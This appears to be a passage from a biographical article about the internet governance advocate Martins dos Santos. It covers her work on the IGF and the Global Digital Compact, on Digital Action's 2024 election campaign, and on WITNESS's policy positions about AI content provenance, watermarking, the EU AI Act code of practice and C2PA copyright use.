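Much of the worry in São Paulo was about the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that governments were still negotiating. Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society complained that only governments were now considering the text and that everyone else would just get briefings. Governments adopted the compact in September 2024, and it also provided for a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

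That December, Martins dos Santos discussed the result at an IGF workshop in Riyadh, transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #209 Multistakeholder Best Practices* (2024). Speaking personally, she said processes like the compact posed "a rather serious risk" to the IGF's bottom-up way of working. She added that some states had always wanted separate or exclusive discussions, and that the compact had increased the tension. She presented the São Paulo guidelines as an attempt to fix the gaps that she and others had seen in the negotiations.

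Flavia Alves, Meta's director of international organisations, was also critical. She said that during the 2015 review of WSIS, the UN had consulted outsiders on successive drafts and published the record, and she had hoped it would do so again. Anriette Esterhuysen, a former MAG chair who moderated the workshop, was more forgiving. She had heard many people call the compact one of the most inclusive processes the General Assembly had ever run, and had seen how much extra work its facilitators took on. Both judgements can be right, because a process can be unusually open for the General Assembly and still give outsiders much less say than the IGF does.

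WSIS+20, the UN's 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, also covered the IGF's mandate. Martins dos Santos endorsed proposals on how to prepare for it from a working group of the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group. The group wanted the 2025 IGF to discuss improvements to its own mandate, include follow-up to the Global Digital Compact in its programme, and build closer relations with the UN institutions responsible for WSIS. She therefore wanted the IGF to take on part of the compact's follow-up, even though she saw the compact as a threat to the forum.

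### The dispute over multistakeholder governance

Her main argument for the multistakeholder model is that it gives civil society a place it would otherwise have to beg for. Governments talk to business because they have a financial interest in doing so, she told the workshop, but "there's literally nothing that obliges governments to go to end users". She also valued the range of people at the IGF, where someone from the Pacific, Brazil or Tanzania can take the microphone.

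She gave the Marco Civil and the LGPD as examples, saying that stakeholders had discussed and "co-written" both laws. That overstates their role, but the Marco Civil does support her basic point, because few of the people whose objections changed its liability rule could have got a private meeting with a minister. The LGPD is a weaker example because businesses won changes to it in Congress.

A participant from Search for Common Ground, a peace-building organisation, doubted that such forums achieve much. In her view, only lawsuits, the threat of fines and severe damage to reputation made technology companies change. The companies had known for years about harm to women and children online, she said, but waited for European regulation before acting, and people in the Global South still lacked the same protection. Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, Denmark's tech ambassador, had raised a similar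 doubt at NETmundial+10, asking how many people had ever gone home from these conferences feeling they had made the internet safer or freer.

Martins dos Santos replied that the IGF is a place to discuss ideas and not a regulator, so people should not judge it as one. That is a fair point, but both of her Brazilian examples are laws, and they changed things because Congress could bind companies. They are much better evidence for public participation in lawmaking than for a forum that cannot make laws. Isabelle Lois, from the Swiss government's communications office, suggested narrowing this gap by taking the written messages from each IGF into the meetings where governments make decisions.

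The objection about money is harder to answer. The same participant spoke of billions of dollars in lobbying against regulation, and Martins dos Santos did not address that directly. Her argument about access implies a partial answer. Companies would lobby governments with or without an IGF, so abolishing the forum would mainly hurt groups that have no other access. Even so, open access is worth more to those who can afford to attend regularly. Alves said Meta had brought staff from several regions to Riyadh, along with specialists in safety and privacy. Martins dos Santos said civil society was there in much smaller numbers than usual and that she missed her colleagues from Latin America.

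She blamed the choice of host, not money, and wanted future hosts to be chosen with participants' safety in mind. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa had made a similar case at NETmundial+10, citing visas and the risks that queer and trans people face in some countries. He also complained that the growing number of forums was wearing out groups with few resources. A safer venue would not solve that problem, and fellowships like the ones Martins dos Santos held in 2017 only help a little, because they pay for a person to attend a meeting but not for the months of preparation.

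States can also argue that they have a democratic mandate, whereas nobody elected Meta or an advocacy group. Esterhuysen touched on this when she asked Lois how multistakeholder cooperation differed from a government's ordinary duty to let the public take part in policy. A critic could tell Martins dos Santos that elections oblige governments to listen to end users. That argument is strong in a democracy with fair elections but weaker at the UN, where many governments have never won a free vote and even elected ones rarely campaign on internet governance.

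Esterhuysen pointed out a different problem for developing countries, whose governments already feel weak beside richer states and also have to deal with companies and campaigners in a multistakeholder forum. Martins dos Santos said that the multilateral and multistakeholder approaches needed balance and that "one should not overcome the other", but she did not discuss the democratic mandate as such.

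ICANN offers some evidence that such a balance is possible. Manal Ismail, an Egyptian official who used to chair its Governmental Advisory Committee, recalled finding the door locked at the first meeting she tried to attend. The committee gradually opened its sessions, and eventually the drafting of its official statements. Live interpretation helped, as did sharing the agenda early, which let officials agree on a position at home before speaking in public.

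Martins dos Santos and Esterhuysen disagreed about who needs to take part. Martins dos Santos said the model does not work if any group is missing, including groups that others dislike. Esterhuysen preferred to define the issue first and then invite the people it affects. For rules on online content and gender-based violence, she would invite Meta, feminist organisations, data brokers, regulators and free-expression advocates. Her approach would spare small organisations many meetings, but it would give considerable power to whoever decides which groups count as affected.

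## Elections and AI-generated media at Digital Action and WITNESS

### The Year of Democracy campaign

Martins dos Santos was Global Campaigns Manager at Digital Action in the run-up to 2024, when more than 2 billion people in over 65 countries were due to vote. Digital Action had brought together the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, an alliance of more than 200 organisations and experts, and the two ran the Year of Democracy campaign. They complained that large technology companies had spent billions protecting US elections and neglected voters in most other countries.

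She set out the campaign's main demands in Open Government Partnership's *Five Asks from Global Coalition for Tech Justice to Big Tech Companies*, a piece that Open Government Partnership credits to her. It appeared shortly before the campaign's launch on 15 September 2023. The coalition wanted each company to draw up a global action plan and one for each country, under which it would:

- apply international human rights and electoral standards to its policies
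- match its spending to the risk of harm instead of the size of the market
- document harm on its platforms and test whether its countermeasures worked
- work with fact-checkers, independent media and civil society, and respect their independence
- give researchers and election monitors access to data, and submit to independent audits

The demand about spending was central to the complaint. A platform that sells few advertisements in a country has little commercial reason to hire moderators who speak its languages, even if a false rumour there could start a riot. The coalition wanted companies to publish their staffing and investment by country and language so outsiders could see the gaps.

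She had picked these five from the ten points in the coalition's *Campaign asks for the 2024 Year of Democracy campaign*. The list includes human rights impact assessments and protections that stay in place after polling day. It also calls on companies to publish their contacts with governments and any government requests to suppress speech. Where the government itself threatens a fair election, the coalition wanted regulators in the companies' home countries to take the lead.

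In October 2023 she moderated a session on the campaign at the Internet Governance Forum (Digital Watch, *Protect people and elections, not Big Tech!*, 2023). The campaign's strategy was to use pressure from the media and elites in the United States and the EU to make companies spend more elsewhere.

By the campaigners' account, the campaign achieved little. Digital Action told the Investor Alliance for Human Rights that the coalition had sent its ten demands to companies in July 2023 and that none had responded adequately. Mona Shtaya, Digital Action's campaigns and partnerships manager, told TIME that the press releases many companies had issued about the elections were often vague and left out details such as the number of moderators per language. In June 2024 the coalition turned to advertisers for help, complaining in *Join us in Calling for Big Tech to Protect People and Elections*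 (2024) that its pleas had "fallen on deaf ears".

All of this comes from the campaign itself, and the word "adequately" leaves open whether it received replies that it thought poor. The coalition had asked Meta to reinvest in CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow posts on its platforms, but Meta instead shut it down in August 2024.

Shtaya thought the companies did more in the United States because they were "legally and politically accountable" there. If she was right and companies mainly respond to the law, the campaign may do little for voters in Bangladesh by creating bad publicity in Washington or Brussels.

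### The move to WITNESS

WITNESS had already supported Martins dos Santos's campaign by signing the coalition's demands before she moved there. Her profiles don't include a starting date. The earliest dated record of her in the job is a July 2025 Tech Policy Press newsletter, where she is identified as a policy and advocacy manager at WITNESS. She worked on the 2024 elections for Digital Action, so she probably moved in late 2024 or the first half of 2025.

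WITNESS describes her job as helping to shape its advocacy and "craft policy inputs" so that video and technology work for human rights. She may well have contributed to many of its submissions to governments, but they appear under the organisation's name.

The newsletter was promoting her article on US trade investigations into other countries' technology rules. According to the summary in WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, she asked whether the investigations were about protecting the internet or spreading deregulation.

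She spoke about AI more directly that autumn, in a statement for WITNESS's *Navigating Human Rights in the EU AI Act*. She called for transparency standards that cover realistic AI-generated content but leave room for satire and allegory. She warned that without good ways to tell authentic from synthetic material, "we risk undermining broader trust in visual truth itself".

Synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered) can do this damage when people believe a fake, or when they dismiss a real recording because it could be fake. Dismissal of real recordings is especially serious for WITNESS, which trains people to film human rights abuses, because a police force can now suggest that AI made a video instead of explaining what it shows.

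In May 2026 WITNESS sent comments to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, about an eight-second video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar. The apparently AI-generated video showed him complaining about automated campaign calls. Someone had posted it on Facebook in November 2025, when Magyar was the leading opposition politician, and he had become prime minister by the time WITNESS wrote about the case. The board dropped the case because the video was no longer online.

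### How marks and detectors work

WITNESS wants AI companies to mark what their systems produce in several ways at once, because each kind of mark has its own weaknesses. It prefers to base these marks on provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The best-known technical standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). WITNESS has taken part in C2PA since 2020 and co-chairs its task force on threats and harms.

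The first layer is signed metadata. When an AI tool exports an image, it adds to the file a record that AI made or altered the image, with a time stamp and a digital signature. If someone later changes the record, the signature no longer matches. But people can delete the whole record, and websites often remove it as a side effect of compressing files.

Cameras and editing programs can attach the same kind of record to real footage, which can endanger the person filming. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, found that C2PA metadata can include the precise location of a recording and details about its creator. If a woman films a police beating from her window, sharing the video with that metadata could reveal her address.

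An invisible watermark is a set of tiny changes that software makes to the pixels or sound, which people don't notice but a detector can read. It can survive when the metadata is gone, and it can carry an identifier that leads back to the missing record. Heavy editing may still destroy it. If the same identifier appears in several videos, someone could work out that one person made them all.

Visible labels are the easiest kind to understand, but they are often easy to remove too. WITNESS pointed out in January 2026 that people were removing the watermarks from videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, within days of its release. Viewers who get used to labels may also mistake an unlabelled fake for a real video, or distrust genuine footage that has no provenance data.

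The remaining option is to use detection tools, some of which only look for marks that a particular company's systems add, so they find nothing if the mark is missing. Forensic detectors look for other traces of AI generation, but they make mistakes, and WITNESS says they work better for some faces, languages and contexts than for others. A false alarm could discredit the police video. Uploading unpublished footage to a company's detector also gives that company a copy.

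WITNESS has proposed its own benchmark for detectors, called TRIED, which also considers whether they are useful to journalists and human rights defenders in practice. WITNESS wants detection tools built into the apps where people see content, so that people don't have to check it on a central website.

### The EU code of practice

WITNESS could press for all this when the European Commission began drafting a code of practice for Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to mark AI-generated content and disclose deepfakes. The code is voluntary, but it shows companies how to comply, and WITNESS said those that sign it would be presumed to comply with the law. WITNESS joined both working groups, one on how AI providers should mark content and one on how businesses that use AI should label it.

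Martins dos Santos and her colleague Jacobo Castellanos explained the organisation's position on the first draft in WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency*. Some participants had argued that requiring several layers of marking was unworkable or went beyond Article 50. The two replied that products from Adobe, Google and OpenAI already combined several layers. This is good evidence that large companies can do so with images and video, but weaker evidence that small developers can, or that the approach works for plain text, which has no file metadata to sign.

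They were more worried that the draft had no privacy safeguards, even though marks that trace content could also help someone trace its creator. They wanted the code to keep personally identifiable information out of marks by default and to limit any other user data to what was strictly necessary.

The second draft added privacy language for watermarks and fingerprinting but not for signed metadata. In fingerprinting, a company keeps a compact description of its outputs to compare with later copies. In its March 2026 response, WITNESS said the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was not enough because people disagree about what counts as personal data in a signed record. WITNESS also warned, in notes on its proposed wording, that other countries would copy the code and that many of them have no equivalent law.

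The second draft had also made the full provenance history optional, partly to protect privacy. WITNESS instead proposed splitting the history in two. Companies would have to keep "system" data, which covers the tools and models used and the order of the edits, and protect data that pointed to individuals, original files or identifying circumstances. If a newspaper used AI to brighten the police video, its readers could learn about the edit without learning who had filmed the video.

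This division is sensible, but the two kinds of data are hard to separate. An unusual combination of camera, software and editing steps could identify someone in a small group of activists even if her name never appears. WITNESS acknowledged that the code would need to define the distinction before it could work legally or technically.

Open-weight models raised a different problem because anyone can download them and generate content without having to mark it. WITNESS therefore wanted developers to build marking into the models during training, those who later adapted the models to preserve it where they could, and the sites that host models to check that it was still there. A determined propagandist could still use an older model without marking, so these measures would make unmarked content harder to produce but would not prevent it.

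WITNESS became more flexible about labels between January and March. It had first asked for a single icon, like an information symbol, that people could click to see how something was made. It opposed separate labels for "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content because users and companies would struggle to tell them apart. By March it would accept categories if the code defined them. The code's second draft asked for categories but had removed the definitions. WITNESS called this "the worst of both worlds" because two platforms could label the same video differently.

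The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026, and Article 50 took effect on 2 August. According to IPTC, a news industry standards body, signatories agree to display EU icons and state whether AI created or manipulated the content. This approach is closer to the categories than to the neutral icon WITNESS first preferred.

In its July 2026 response, WITNESS welcomed the code's requirements for free detection tools and for layered marking, which it had argued was feasible. But the code did not adopt WITNESS's position on what the layers should contain. It only encourages companies to provide a fuller provenance record or to mark content from open-weight models, and WITNESS thought the code's rules on public reporting were weak. The Commission has promised to review the code at least every two years.

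### The surveillance risk

WITNESS and the Forum on Information and Democracy hosted a meeting in Geneva on 8 July 2026 that addressed the dangers of provenance. Martins dos Santos and Mahsa Alimardani, an associate director at WITNESS, guided the day's discussions, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*. The organisation's account of the meeting quotes neither of them.

Castellanos presented a new report on how C2PA data could expose people. It describes seven scenarios in which someone uses provenance systems to surveil, profile or identify people. He still called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", but wanted safeguards added while companies and standards bodies were building the system.

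In one hypothetical scenario, a documentary filmmaker's distributors require her to use C2PA-enabled software. When she installs it, she enters her name, e-mail address and country, as most people would. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. Masnick retells the story in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) to argue that she could be at risk without having used AI. The scenario illustrates how exposure could happen but does not show how often it does.

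*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes technical ways to reduce the risk, from signing under a pseudonym to signing anonymously. These would help the filmmaker, although a pseudonym she used for years would still connect her videos. They also hide her identity only in the signature, so a location elsewhere in the metadata or a recognisable view from a window could still give her away.

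Paquin also expects that platforms may one day favour content with a verified origin, as the web came to favour secure connections. People who have good reason to stay anonymous would then reach a smaller audience. WITNESS's response to the final EU code refers to a "right to remain unverified", which would mean little if platforms ranked unsigned content too low to be seen.

### The dispute over copyright

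In October 2026 WITNESS and Digital Medusa, an internet governance group, urged the European Commission not to use the C2PA standard for copyright management. According to WITNESS's *Policy submissions & advisory opinions*, they argued that C2PA was designed to establish provenance and authenticity, and that using it to manage rights could endanger creators' privacy, anonymity, safety and freedom of expression.

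The background is a dispute over using copyrighted works to train AI. EU copyright law lets developers mine publicly available works unless the rightsholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that in December 2025 the Commission began asking which technical protocols providers should have to recognise.

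The Commission's survey mentioned opt-outs in C2PA. In January 2026 C2PA replied that its standard contained no such feature and that rights management was out of scope. But C2PA had designed the standard so others could extend it, and a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, had developed a way to attach opt-outs to individual files on top of C2PA.

Photographers have a strong case for putting the opt-out inside the file. The main alternative is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers what to leave alone. A photographer can edit that file on her own site, but not on the sites of newspapers and blogs that republish her pictures. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, asked the Commission in June 2026 to recognise opt-outs in IPTC metadata, an older way of describing photographs. A C2PA signature could also reveal whether anyone had altered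 the opt-out.

*Copyright and Tech Paper Trail*, a Copyright Society panel (2025), began with an author's moral rights to be named and to prevent others from distorting a work. A signed record that stays with a picture could help protect both rights.

The technology industry has practical objections. In *Copyright & AI*, the Disruptive Competition Project argues that a signature can identify the camera or program that made a file but cannot prove who owns the copyright, because owners can sell their rights while old copies keep the old record. Like WITNESS, it also cites the danger to journalists and whistleblowers. These objections may be valid even though AI developers have an obvious interest in keeping opt-outs few and simple.

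C2PA's harms assessment, *Initial Adoption Assessment*, lists "more extensive copyright trolling" as a possible result of better attribution data. Copyright trolls use copyright claims mainly to extract money.

A photographer who wants payment needs people to know whom to pay, while someone filming police violence may need to stay anonymous. A picture agency could get around this conflict by claiming rights in its own name and keeping the photographer's name private. A voluntary system would also let the person filming disclose nothing. But the fictional filmmaker's software was also voluntary until her distributors required it. WITNESS's objection is therefore most convincing against a rule that makes C2PA the normal way to claim rights, and weaker against an optional feature for agencies.

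### The UN dialogue on AI

In a submission on AI governance dated 7 May 2026, WITNESS called for an approach based on human rights, with fair participation, transparency and accountability. Its priorities included action against deepfakes and rules that work across borders.

The Geneva meeting took place in the same week as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was set up under the Global Digital Compact. WITNESS then contributed to a civil society assessment of the dialogue as a member of the Global Digital Rights Coalition. The coalition called the dialogue a constructive start but criticised the imbalance of power between richer and poorer countries, the small role of marginalised groups and the uneven attention to human rights.

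The assessment also urged governments to take a "precautionary approach" to AI development. Precaution generally means acting against a serious possible harm before there is firm proof of it. Supporters can argue that some harms, such as the exposure of a source, cannot be undone. Critics usually object that delay also has drawbacks, and that almost any new technology could conceivably do serious harm. Much depends on what governments would do, since the phrase could justify anything from impact assessments to a halt in development.

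The assessment represents the coalition's views. Martins dos Santos has made no known public statement on catastrophic AI risk or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.
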